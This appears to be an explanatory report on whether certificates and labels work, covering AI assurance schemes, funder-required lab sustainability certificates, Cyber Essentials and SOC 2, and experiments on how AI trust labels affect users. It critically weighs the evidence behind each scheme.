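The engineering association IEEE certifies both people and products through its CertifAIEd programme, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The product certificate is closer to a procedural one, because assessors examine the "ethics governance" of a system's design and implementation. Vienna was the first city to earn it. IEEE lists the price as "size and scope dependent". It also licenses individuals to carry out a more limited assessment, which it calls a bridge between an unaudited product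 and a certified one. The name CertifAIEd can therefore refer to a person's qualification, an assessment or a full product certificate, and a buyer needs to check which one is meant.

BSI has moved further into assessing products. In October 2026, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that it had launched three schemes. One covers high-risk biometric systems, another covers the performance of large language models, and the third covers how developers manage a product's risks. The language-model scheme would come closest to what Larkspur's clinics would want, if it measured performance on messages like theirs.

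AIQA, a Chicago company, launched a seal for products in November 2026. AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) presents the seal as a way for buyers to check how a company runs the AI in its product, which is a claim about governance rather than how well the product works. AIQA had already introduced a governance score based on 250 factors. GARP (2026) reports that the score's method draws on the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. AIQA's chairman compares the score to a credit rating. The comparison is ambitious because investors can eventually check credit ratings against actual defaults, while a governance score has no equally obvious outcome to check it against.

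### A comparison of ten instruments

The fullest comparison is in the July 2026 paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, which the Digital Trust Council published. They chose ten instruments of very different kinds, including laws, guidelines, tests and certificates, and rated each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The Swiss Digital Trust Label, from an organisation called the Swiss Digital Initiative, did best as a signal to buyers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe it as a recognised mark for consumers that has also proved useful in procurement. Their ratings of the three voluntary certificates were:

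| Dimension | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | None | Partial | Partial |
| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Assurance | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Coverage of the life cycle | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Signal to buyers | None | Partial | Strong |

Six of the ten instruments got "none" for their signal to buyers, three got "partial", and only the Swiss label got "strong". The researchers conclude that the market for trustworthy AI is failing because buyers can't use the results of existing assessments. But only one of the six that got "none" is a certificate, ISO/IEC 42001. The other five are two sets of international principles, the American risk framework, a public safety test for models and the toolkits that companies use internally. Nobody designed these five to work as labels, so the finding is less damning for certificates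 than it first appears.

The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements, based on documents rather than on how buyers behaved. The researchers describe eight dimensions, but their published table has only seven. They have an interest in the result, since they propose a new kind of certification to fill the gap they find, and one of them works for the Digital Trust Council. However, they say they endorse no particular scheme.

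They also found that none of the ten instruments requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves, and they want certificates to require it, at least at the higher levels. A clinic would want to know whether Larkspur's assistant helps patients get care sooner, but a funder concerned only with safety might not. Adding benefits to the score could also make a useful but dangerous product look better than it should.

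The rating of "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 seems to conflict with CEPA's description of the standard as "AI's first global trust mark", but the two may refer to different buyers. CEPA is thinking of nervous corporate customers, whose purchasing departments can read a certificate and ask about its scope. A patient at one of Larkspur's clinics would probably not know the standard. Neither source measured whether the certificate changes what anyone buys.

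## What happens when funders require a certificate?

Two major British medical charities, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome, now expect the laboratories they fund to hold a certificate. It covers environmental practices such as recycling and freezer use, not AI, but it shows how researchers and universities respond when grants depend on passing an audit. Research Professional News reported in *Wellcome and CRUK policies on environmental impact* that both charities released their rules on 25 April 2024. Laboratories had about 20 months to comply.

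### The two rules

The stricter rule is in Cancer Research UK's *Environmental sustainability in research*. It applies to funding calls that close on or after 1 January 2026, and covers applicants in Britain and abroad. Each person who leads or jointly leads an application must have a certificate by the final submission, and anyone who can't show one is ineligible. The University of Cambridge's *Wellcome and Cancer Research UK sustainability requirements* gives the required level as Silver from LEAF, My Green Lab or an equivalent. LEAF, the Laboratory Efficiency Assessment Framework, comes from University College London and has Bronze, Silver and Gold levels. My Green Lab, an American non-profit, runs a similar scheme.

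In its *Environmental sustainability funding policy*, Wellcome asks only for the lowest level by the end of 2025, though it expects to ask for more later. The policy states no penalty. The University of Cambridge tells its researchers to have the certificate by the award stage, so a lab could apply first and earn it while Wellcome considers the proposal. The University of Oxford is more cautious and, in its handbook for researchers, *LEAF* (2026), tells groups to get certified before they apply to either charity.

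Cancer Research UK exempts people who may be unable to comply. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers often have no authority over how a lab runs, so they don't need a certificate. The funder also exempts applicants for several fellowships and group leaders whose contracts began less than 18 months before the deadline. Groups that work only at desks or on computers are exempt because certificates for them are still in development. This last exemption would cover much AI research, even though Wellcome points out that training models takes a lot of energy.

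### What a lab has to do, and who checks

*Advancing Environmentally Sustainable Health Research* (Smith, Feijao and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Europe study for Wellcome, gives examples of LEAF's criteria. For Bronze, a lab needs recycling bins and legible labels, and staff must switch off idle equipment. For Silver, it must also cut its single-use plastic, have a plan for freezer breakdowns and close its fume cupboards (ventilated cabinets that draw off dangerous vapours) when not in use. One Gold criterion is a clear catalogue of at least 80% of samples or chemicals.

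My Green Lab surveys staff about recommended actions and awards the lab Bronze for carrying out 40% of them, Silver for 50% and the top level for 80%. LEAF requires all the relevant actions at a level and at the levels below it, whereas a My Green Lab applicant can choose which areas to work on. Two labs with Silver certificates could therefore both qualify for a Cancer Research UK grant after making quite different improvements.

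Both schemes assess academic labs without relying on visits from outside inspectors. My Green Lab reviews the survey answers and asks for documents if something looks inconsistent. In LEAF, either an administrator at the lab's institution or another lab does the assessment. The University of Oxford pairs groups that want the same level but come from different departments, and each audits the other, online or in person. A coordinator then approves the result.

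Peer auditors know how a lab works and can pass on useful ideas. But each pair has an obvious reason to be lenient, and both groups work for a university that would lose grants if its labs failed. A funder that relies on these certificates is largely relying on the university's assessment of itself.

Leniency mattered less when LEAF was voluntary. Franssen, Giannini and Johnson interviewed eight users at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam for *LEAF in the Netherlands* (2022). The users liked the flexible criteria, and one was pleased that a lab could still get its certificate if its institute prevented it from meeting a requirement. Franssen et al. thought friendly auditing suited groups that had joined because they wanted to improve, but warned that if certificates became mandatory, researchers might start to treat the certificate as the goal and the audit as "another hoop to jump through".

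### How universities responded

Universities made it easier to apply. Oxford used to accept LEAF submissions only from individual research groups. Its *LEAF and Funding Compliance* says that groups in the same department can submit together, as can whole buildings with permission. The university also set separate deadlines for Bronze and the higher levels to cope with the expected rush, and temporarily exempted groups that arrived after the submission window.

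A joint submission makes sense where groups share freezers and waste bins. At the Princess Máxima Center, a Dutch children's cancer institute, all the research groups share their labs, and Franssen and colleagues found that many of the changes made for LEAF applied to about 25 groups, including those that hadn't joined. But a joint certificate is weaker evidence about any one group, since a careless group could rely on its neighbours' work. Researchers who compared certified and uncertified groups in that building would also underestimate the effect of certification, because the uncertified groups had changed too.

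It is harder to tell how much the rule changed. By 2026 more than 400 Oxford labs were taking part, but the programme had been growing since 2021. In *LEAF readiness to meet funder requirements*, the University of Oxford's sustainability team told researchers that most labs probably met many of the Bronze criteria already. For those labs, Wellcome's condition would mainly produce paperwork. The funders accept a LEAF certificate for three years. Renewing at the same level can take even less work, because the lab starts from its previous answers, though Oxford asks it to update them.

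The University of Liverpool's *Our progress* gives figures from June 2026, almost six months after Cancer Research UK's rule took effect. In health and life sciences, 51 of 64 participating labs held Silver or Gold, compared with 35 of 82 in science and engineering, as one would expect if medical researchers were responding to the Silver requirement. But 20 of the health labs held Gold, which neither charity requires, compared with 5 in science and engineering. Something besides the grant condition must have motivated some of the Gold labs, and the health labs may have been ahead before the rule existed.

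Utrecht University in the Netherlands had relied mainly on volunteers. Di Marco, Heesbeen and colleagues (2026), in *From grassroots to strategy*, report that a third of the university's research labs had engaged with LEAF but at most 9% had earned a certificate. Grant conditions may partly explain the contrast with British universities, but they aren't the only difference. Franssen and Johnson (2021), in *The implementation of LEAF at public research organisations in the biomedical sciences*, noted that some British universities had sustainability departments with up to 20 staff, while Dutch ones often had a single manager and a few students.

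### Does a certified lab save £3,700 a year?

Oxford tells its researchers that LEAF could save each lab an average of £3,700 and about 3 tonnes of CO2e a year. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. LEAF's founder gives the same figures in *Environmentally Sustainable Science and LEAF* (Farley) for a pilot in Britain and Ireland from 2018 to 2020.

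The pilot's savings were largely self-reported. Universities UK's *LEAF* describes the first year's total of £400,000 as the users' own estimate. According to UCL's *LEAF User Guide* (2021), calculators in the later online version compare a lab's current entries with its own baseline, and users can add other initiatives with their own estimates of the savings. This method has no comparison group, so a lab could count the saving from replacing an old freezer that it would have replaced anyway.

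The calculators are also optional, and Smith and colleagues found that only about a fifth of labs used them. Labs with large savings may have been more willing to use them. The pilot's totals suggest that the £3,700 average leaves some groups out. Franssen and Johnson give total savings of £641,000 for 235 research groups, which is about £2,700 each. Smith and colleagues attribute the £3,700 to each organisation, but that can't be right, because the 23 organisations that took part would then have saved only about £85,000 in total.

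Farley also reports that 74% of participants thought LEAF was driving new good practice and not just confirming what they already did. This is some evidence that LEAF changed what participants did, but it comes from the opinions of volunteers, 52% of whom had used a similar system before.

Two later Dutch studies looked at particular equipment:

| Study | Labs | Method | Money saved per lab per year | CO2e saved per lab per year |
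|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farley, 2018–2020 pilot | At least 225 submissions | Participants' reports | £3,700 | 2.9 tonnes |
| Franssen and colleagues | 5 labs in Rotterdam | Interviews and LEAF's calculators | €510 | 4.4 tonnes |
| Di Marco and colleagues | 1 facility in Utrecht | Electricity meters, usage records and estimates | €1,500 | 2.9 tonnes |

The pilot counted savings on waste and consumables as well as energy, so its money figure should be higher. The carbon figures are similar, but they rest on different assumptions about how much carbon dioxide generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity emits. The Rotterdam estimate works out at about 0.52 kg, while the Utrecht team used 0.19 kg. With Utrecht's assumption, each Rotterdam lab would have saved only about 1.6 tonnes.

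The Utrecht study is the most careful of the three. Di Marco and colleagues monitored a facility of 16 lab rooms for 12 weeks in early 2024 and again a year later, after it had earned Bronze. They metered much of the equipment and estimated the rest. Electricity use fell by 38% for the cold storage and ovens that the lab had targeted, and by 5% overall. About 60% of the saving came from the ovens. Eight of the nine had been running day and night, and staff began switching them off by default.

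That looks like a real change in conduct, and the researchers identified exactly which machines it involved. But they had no uncertified lab for comparison, so staff might have turned the ovens off anyway, perhaps to save money. The result also may not apply to other labs. Di Marco and colleagues calculate that the university could save 750 megawatt-hours a year by extending Bronze to all its labs, but this assumes that the others waste as much as this one did, and a lab that already switched off its ovens would save much less.

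They also found that ventilation used about 80% of the facility's energy and the Bronze work did not systematically address it. A funder that asks for Bronze is therefore mostly requiring improvements in the other 20%. Silver does more because it includes closing fume cupboards.

Wellcome had reason to know how thin the evidence was. A study it had commissioned from Smith and colleagues found assessments of only 27 of the 146 sustainability initiatives it identified, and a lack of high-quality evidence on whether such initiatives work. Wellcome announced its rule less than nine months after the study's date. The decision is defensible because switching off an oven costs almost nothing, but requiring an expensive certificate on the same evidence would be harder to defend.

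According to Oxford's handbook, UKRI, the government's research funding body, has no such requirement but hopes to introduce one by 2029. Until then, researchers could run a better test by comparing changes in electricity use between labs that depend on Cancer Research UK and similar labs that depend on UKRI. The comparison would be imperfect, because many labs have several funders and share buildings, but it would measure the effect of the grant condition itself.

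### Costs to small teams and newcomers

Fees are a small part of the cost for a large university. Smith and colleagues put LEAF's price in 2023 at £1,100–2,600 per institution, depending on size. At the top price, Oxford would pay £6.50 for each of 400 labs, while an institute with two labs would pay at least £550 for each. My Green Lab charged $350–500 per academic lab and $2,800–4,000 per commercial lab, with discounts for organisations that enrolled several, so a start-up with one lab would have paid about eight times as much as a university group.

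Staff time costs more. In the first year of the LEAF pilot, 85% of users and organisers spent ten hours or less on certification, but in the second year 60% spent at least ten. Just over half of the Utrecht volunteers who gave an estimate had spent at least five hours a week for about ten months, or more than 200 hours each. Some of that time probably went on measurements that LEAF doesn't require. Even so, the €1,500 the Utrecht facility saved on electricity in a year would not pay for much of it.

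Volunteers often have temporary jobs. At Sanquin, another Dutch research organisation, LEAF slowed down after the postdoctoral researcher who introduced it left. A large university can assign the work to permanent staff, so a certificate may partly reflect how much administrative help a lab has. If so, a funder that requires one would turn away small teams for reasons unrelated to how they run their labs.

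Allowing more time helps newcomers, but the funder's timetable has to fit the certifier's. Oxford runs one LEAF cycle a year, with submissions due in May and certificates issued in July, and gives no extensions. A group leader who started there in June 2026, just too late for that year's cycle, would be exempt from Cancer Research UK's requirement until December 2027. She could earn a certificate in July 2027, but if she missed that cycle, she would have to wait until July 2028 and couldn't apply to Cancer Research UK for about seven months after her exemption ended.

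A funder can also pay for certification. Wellcome lets applicants request the cost of adding the lead applicant's lab to LEAF or My Green Lab, and it pays for technical experts to measure a project's emissions. But a lab that needs its certificate by the award stage has to pay for it before the grant arrives, and gets nothing back if its application fails. Both charities also fund the improvements themselves by covering greener equipment and materials that cost more.

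An AI funder would face much larger costs. In the earlier example, complying cost a careful lab $30,000 and a careless one $80,000, so only the careful lab sought a certificate worth $60,000. Suppose $25,000 of each lab's cost is the audit fee, and the funder pays it. The careless lab's cost falls to $55,000, so it now gains $5,000 by reforming. The funder also pays the careful lab's fee, though that lab's practices don't change. The funder could save money by paying only for improvements, but that would reward labs for having been careless.

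Alternatively, the funder could release part of an AI grant at once and the rest after certification. A small, careful team that is short of cash could then use the first payment to hire testers and prepare for the audit. A team might take the first payment and never get certified, so it should be an amount the funder can afford to lose.

### Investors in AI companies

Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, could make certification a condition of investment. In the survey described earlier, most investors linked responsible AI to financial success, but few rated their own firms' assessment of AI risk as good. Reframe Venture, which works with investors on responsible investment, ran the survey with two partners between September 2025 and February 2026 (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*).

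The 14% who gave their firms a good rating amount to about eight people, and the sample wasn't random. Reframe Venture appealed for respondents in its newsletter when it had 50 responses and wanted 100. Investors who read the newsletter and answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the true share who link responsible AI to profit may be lower than 73%. Reframe Venture also offers investors training and a tool for checking AI companies, and demand for both should rise if investors decide they lack expertise.

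Most respondents seem not to have acted on their belief that careful companies do better on average. UK Private Capital (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying a stake. An investor can hold this belief and still back a careless company that is growing quickly. The belief could also be true even if care doesn't cause success, since good management may make a company both careful and profitable.

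ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe Venture's research lead, adds that only 27% of respondents thought their firms had enough in-house expertise on responsible AI, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general. Firms without expertise in responsible AI would find a certificate attractive but would be the least able to choose one. An investor who didn't know what ISO/IEC 42001 covers might mistake Larkspur's certificate for proof that the assistant is safe.

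Venture firms may face pressure from the pension funds and other institutions that supply their money. About half of the respondents expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund, and in the United States these institutions have begun asking directly how firms manage AI risk. A venture firm might then ask its companies for certificates mainly to have an answer. But as a part-owner of each company, it would also gain if certification prevented a costly failure or helped the company win customers. The article argues that large companies' purchasing rules are already making responsible AI a condition of sale.

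## What happens when governments and firms buy only from certified suppliers?

Dubai's finance department has urged government bodies to buy AI services only from companies that hold the Dubai AI Seal. In Britain, suppliers need a cybersecurity certificate called Cyber Essentials for some government contracts. Like a grant condition, a purchasing rule can give firms a reason to get a certificate they would not otherwise want. The two schemes have very different criteria, so firms do different things to qualify.

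### The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of the Dubai Future Foundation, launched the seal in January 2025. It is free, and companies licensed in Dubai that offer AI products or services can apply online. The centre gives each successful company a serial number that buyers can look up and places it in one of six tiers, from lowest to highest: E, D, C, B, A and S.

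According to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025), the tiers reflect how much a company contributes to Dubai's economy, so they are not safety grades. The centre also checks that a company actually provides AI, which helps buyers who can't tell for themselves. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, a law firm's summary of the scheme, lists some of the questions on the application form. These include whether the company sells software that contains machine learning and whether it only uses machine learning within some other product.

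The official criteria contain little about safety. The launch notice, Dubai Protocol's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'* (2025), refers to six criteria but names only four: the company's activities, the number of its AI specialists, its current and future projects, and its partnerships. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's summary, *Dubai AI Seal*, has a slightly different list that includes "data security, transparency, and accountability standards". That is the only criterion related to safety, and the summary gives no test or minimum for it. The centre's assessors may ask for evidence, but a buyer can't tell from the seal what they accepted.

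If Larkspur had 15 employees and one product, it might get an E even if its assistant never missed an emergency, while a much larger company with a carelessly built product could get an A. To move up, Larkspur would have to hire more AI specialists, find partners or take on bigger projects. The seal could therefore have a treatment effect, but mainly on the size of Larkspur's business in Dubai. That fits the centre's stated aim of speeding up the growth of the local AI industry.

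Companies that hold the Dubai AI Seal advertise it as a sign of secure and ethical AI. Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* reports that 325 companies had applied within months of the launch, and that IBM and the telecoms group e& were among the first to reach tier S. IBM's regional manager linked the award to secure and transparent AI. The head of InnovaSense, another certified company, called the seal "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI". A clinic that read these statements could easily mistake tier S for a safety rating.

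It isn't clear how strict the purchasing rule is. The launch notice said that companies must have the seal to become partners in government projects, but Gulf News' *UAE goes AI* described it as not yet mandatory when the 325 companies had applied. In October 2025 the finance department "urged" government bodies to restrict AI contracts to certified companies, but its head spoke of "requiring" the seal in the same announcement (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*). The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) treated the announcement as a reminder. Nayeem's *Is your Dubai AI business certified?* (2026) still presented the seal as a way to win government contracts.

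Few companies that want government work would go without a free seal. But a careless AI company can get it as easily as a careful one, so by Spence's reasoning the seal can't help a buyer tell the two apart. Requiring the seal does keep out companies that only pretend to provide AI, and companies without a licence in Dubai.

### South Korea's two preferences

A government can also favour some suppliers without excluding the rest. South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, does this for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in fields such as health care and energy that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. As Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains, companies should try to assess how such a system affects fundamental rights, but they don't have to. However, government agencies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products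 that have been assessed.

A purchasing preference for companies that assess their products rewards something closer to safety than business size. However, companies conduct the assessments themselves, so the preference is for first-party assessment rather than certification. A company could also find serious problems in its product and still qualify, unless the agency reads the results.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 added a second preference, for AI products in general. Shin & Kim's Korean-language briefing, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), says that under the government's draft decree of May 2026, a product would qualify if the national AI industry association confirmed that it uses AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* adds that officials who buy AI are not liable for resulting losses unless they acted intentionally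 or with gross negligence. The government approved a revised decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

Confirmation that a product uses AI is about as informative as the lowest tier of the Dubai seal. It could lead an agency to choose an AI product over ordinary software that does the job more reliably. The protection from liability is meant to make officials less afraid of new technology, but it also gives them less reason to check what they buy. Another article of the Act, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, covers support for verifying and certifying the safety of AI. Giving priority to products with those certificates would reward safety more directly.

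A certificate's value depends partly on whether the buyer prefers certified suppliers or excludes all others. Suppose four equally strong firms bid for a contract that would earn the winner $600,000 in profit, so each has a one-in-four chance. If a certificate raises one firm's chance to one in three, it adds $50,000 to that firm's expected profit. That is more than the $30,000 the careful lab in the earlier example would spend to comply, but less than the $80,000 the careless lab would have to spend.

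If the buyer instead excludes uncertified firms, a firm without a certificate cannot win. The certificate is then worth $150,000 even if all four bidders hold it, so the careless lab will want one too, and it will reform if the certifier is good at catching fakes. A strict rule is therefore better than a preference for changing the careless lab, but worse for finding out which lab is careful. It also does more harm if the criteria are poor, because every bidder has to satisfy them.

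### Cyber Essentials

Britain's certificate, Cyber Essentials, has much narrower criteria than Dubai's. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains how it began. The NCSC's forerunner had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were not cutting-edge, and one or more of five basic controls would have stopped the attacks. The government launched a certificate for those controls in 2014.

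Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes the five controls:

- a firewall that lets in only safe and necessary connections from the internet
- secure settings on computers and other devices
- accounts only for authorised people, with access only to what they need
- protection against malicious software
- prompt installation of security updates

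The scheme deals with common attacks, which the NCSC compares to a thief checking whether the front door is unlocked. An advanced attacker can still breach an organisation that has all five controls if they target it specifically.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, independent testers also check a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last one year. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held the basic certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus. So for about two-thirds of certified suppliers, buyers were relying largely on the supplier's own answers.

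Central government requires the certificate for contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. This rule seems to have led many firms to get certified. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of users gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified, the most common answer. Users also reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate. Monthly certifications rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

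Even so, The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. That figure makes the scheme look less successful than it was among the firms most likely to bid for large contracts. About 95% of British businesses have fewer than ten staff, and many of them never sell to the government. Figures from 2023 show how much uptake depends on size:

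| Number of staff | Share of businesses certified |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.2% |
| 10–49 | 3.8% |
| 50–249 | 12.6% |
| 250 or more | 30.8% |

Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record that low uptake made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money. He thought the government had offered firms too many incentives and no penalties, but he doubted that requiring every firm to hold the certificate would be worth the cost of enforcement. A purchasing rule is cheaper to enforce because the government only has to check the firms it pays.

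### When private buyers join in

A government rule applies only to the government's own suppliers, but those suppliers can require the same of theirs. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 15% of users had made Cyber Essentials mandatory for their suppliers, and another 33% were actively considering it. In October 2024 the government published a joint statement with six large banks and building societies. The Record described it as a pledge by these lenders to add the certificate to their supplier requirements. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, the minister for cybersecurity, said only that the banks would be exploring ways to expand the certificate's role.

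SOC 2, the American standard for protecting customers' data, needed no law because large corporate buyers demanded it. The standard comes from the professional body for American accountants, and an accounting firm writes the report on each supplier. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's safeguards on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months.

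Demand for audit reports can spread from large customers to smaller ones. A software company with 50 corporate customers could face 50 security questionnaires a year, and it can answer most of the questions with one report. Once a few large customers insist on the report, the company has to pay for the audit anyway and can show the result to everyone else. Smaller buyers can then ask for it at no cost to themselves, and competitors without one start to lose sales. Purchasing managers also have a personal reason to insist on it, because choosing an audited supplier is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

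Cyber Essentials users report similar savings. Nearly half (48%) told Pye Tait Consulting that they spent less time checking a potential supplier if it held the basic certificate, and 59% said the same of the Plus certificate. As suppliers, 76% found that the certificate made it easier to satisfy their own customers.

If a hospital group stops sending engineers to test Larkspur's assistant because Larkspur has a certificate, the assistant may get less scrutiny than before. Relying on the certificate is reasonable if the certifier tests the assistant at least as well as the engineers did, but not if the certifier only reviews a questionnaire or examines something else. A SOC 2 report on Larkspur, for example, would cover how it protects patients' messages, but not whether the assistant recognises an emergency.

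Even when almost every software company has a SOC 2 report, a buyer can still compare suppliers by reading the reports, because a Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any failures. A buyer who only checks that the report exists is using it as a label and can't compare suppliers this way.

### Do certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims?

British officials often cite the reported 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with Cyber Essentials controls in place as evidence that the scheme works. The figure comes from *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The following month, Clark told an anniversary event that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. In a leaflet, the NCSC restated the figure as "92% more resilient".

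Anne W attributes the 92% figure to the company that provides the free cyberattack insurance included with certification. According to Pye Tait Consulting, an earlier version of the figure, 80% for claims made in 2022, came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. The 92% figure probably rests on the same kind of comparison.

That is better than comparing certified organisations with all British businesses, many of which have no insurance to claim on. But Clark, Anne W and IASME all give the figure without a sample size or any adjustment for other differences between the groups, and those differences could account for much of it.

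Suppose an insurer reports that certified policyholders make 92% fewer claims than uncertified ones, with 0.8 claims a year per 1,000 organisations compared with 10. This difference doesn't show how many claims certification prevented, because the certified organisations might have made fewer claims anyway. If they would have made 8 per 1,000 without the certificate, certification prevented 90% of their claims. If they were already careful and would have made only 1.6, it prevented half, and if they would have made 0.8 anyway, it prevented none.

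Differences in company size could bias the figure in either direction. Certified businesses with a turnover under £20 million automatically receive £25,000 of cover, according to *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026), a guide by the IT company Knowall. If the uncertified policyholders include larger firms, those firms would make more claims even if the certificate had no effect, because they have more staff to deceive and more computers to break into. If the uncertified policyholders are mostly tiny, the comparison would understate the certificate's effect.

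The effect of industry is just as hard to predict. IT companies hold 12% of the certificates and financial companies 10%, the two largest shares. Before applying, an IT company probably knew more about security than a restaurant did, but a financial company may attract more attackers.

How secure organisations were before certification probably matters most. Users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have put the five controls in place without the certificate. If so, certification had little effect on them, and most of the 92% is a selection effect. Pye Tait Consulting suspect that they were overconfident, and some users said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses, which they then fixed. Even organisations certified to the broader security standard ISO/IEC 27001 don't always have all five controls. Of 53 that held that certificate but not Cyber Essentials,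 42% said they met only some of them.

The free insurance could itself distort the comparison, because certified firms might make fewer claims without being any safer. A certified firm may have a policy only because it came with the certificate, while an uncertified firm had to seek one out, perhaps because it expected to need it (adverse selection). A certified firm might also forget that it has cover and never claim for an attack.

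There is still good reason to think the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet vulnerabilities examined. Without the controls, all of those vulnerabilities were harmful. A firm that lacked the controls and adopted them to win a contract should therefore have become safer, but it is unclear how many certified firms lacked them beforehand.

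An insurer could better estimate whether certification reduces claims by following firms from before they were certified and comparing the change in their claims with the change at similar uncertified firms. The insurer can set its prices without this estimate, but a government needs it if its purchasing rule is meant to make suppliers safer.

### What the 2024 evaluation measured

Clark presented the insurance figure and Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation in the same speech, but they are separate kinds of evidence. The evaluators chose not to measure how many attacks the controls had prevented, because attacks can be rare and organisations may not report them. They relied mainly on surveys of 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate.

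The most quoted result is that 82% of users were confident that the controls protect against common threats. This is an opinion about security, and the respondents may not be typical. Certification bodies emailed the survey to organisations they had assessed, and nobody knows how many received it. Users who were pleased with the scheme may have been more willing to answer.

The survey of uncertified organisations is another reason for caution. They reported similarly high understanding of cybersecurity and confidence in it, which Pye Tait Consulting thinks is probably overconfidence. That may be right, but certified organisations can be wrong about their own security too.

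Certified organisations were more worried about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for the others. Certification may have taught them about the danger, or worried organisations may have been more likely to apply. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, though 85% of users said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

Clark said that organisations that require the certificate from third parties have fewer incidents through those parties. In the evaluation, however, only 8% of users had noticed a reduction in such incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

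St James's Place, which sells financial advice through a network of partner firms, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across that network. IASME quotes the company as reporting about 80% fewer security incidents, which the company attributes to the scheme's controls. Because the requirement covers the whole network, the fall is unlikely to come just from careful firms choosing to apply, as it could in the insurance data. But incidents might have fallen for other reasons, such as better software or the departure of careless firms, and the company gives no comparison with a similar network that lacked the requirement. Cyber Essentials Plus also includes testing, so the result may not hold for buyers who accept only the questionnaire.

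## Do buyers and users respond to a safety label on AI?

When no rule requires anyone to buy from certified suppliers, a label earns Larkspur money only if it changes what people choose. In the earlier example, the careless lab would reform only if more than 80% of clinics noticed the label and cared about it. Experiments on AI labels have mostly measured whether people say they trust a labelled system more, which is easier to measure than whether the label changes their choices.

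### Experiments in which labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison) and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Swiss Digital Trust Label, said that both systems had earned it, and asked for new ratings.

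| Average rating | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These effects are small to medium, and the study's design probably exaggerates them. The same people answered before and after being introduced to the label, so many could have guessed how their answers were supposed to change. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing a label.

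de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some participants and not to others. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with an AI system. In the first experiment, with 128 people recruited mainly through social media, a simple label raised their intention to use such a system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the simple label raised it by 2.2 points and a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

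The third experiment is the most informative because its 846 participants resembled the British population. It also had the smallest effect. Average intention was 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without it, and the effect was about the same for high-stakes uses as for music recommendations. The effect may be even smaller in practice, because the researchers told participants when a system had not received a certificate, which few companies would advertise.

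Participants in the third experiment also rated a second, uncertified system. Those who had seen a label on the first system rated their intention to use the second at 3.0 on average, compared with 3.3 among those who had seen no label. If this happens in real markets, a careful start-up that can't afford an audit will lose customers when its rivals get certified.

### The robo-adviser experiment

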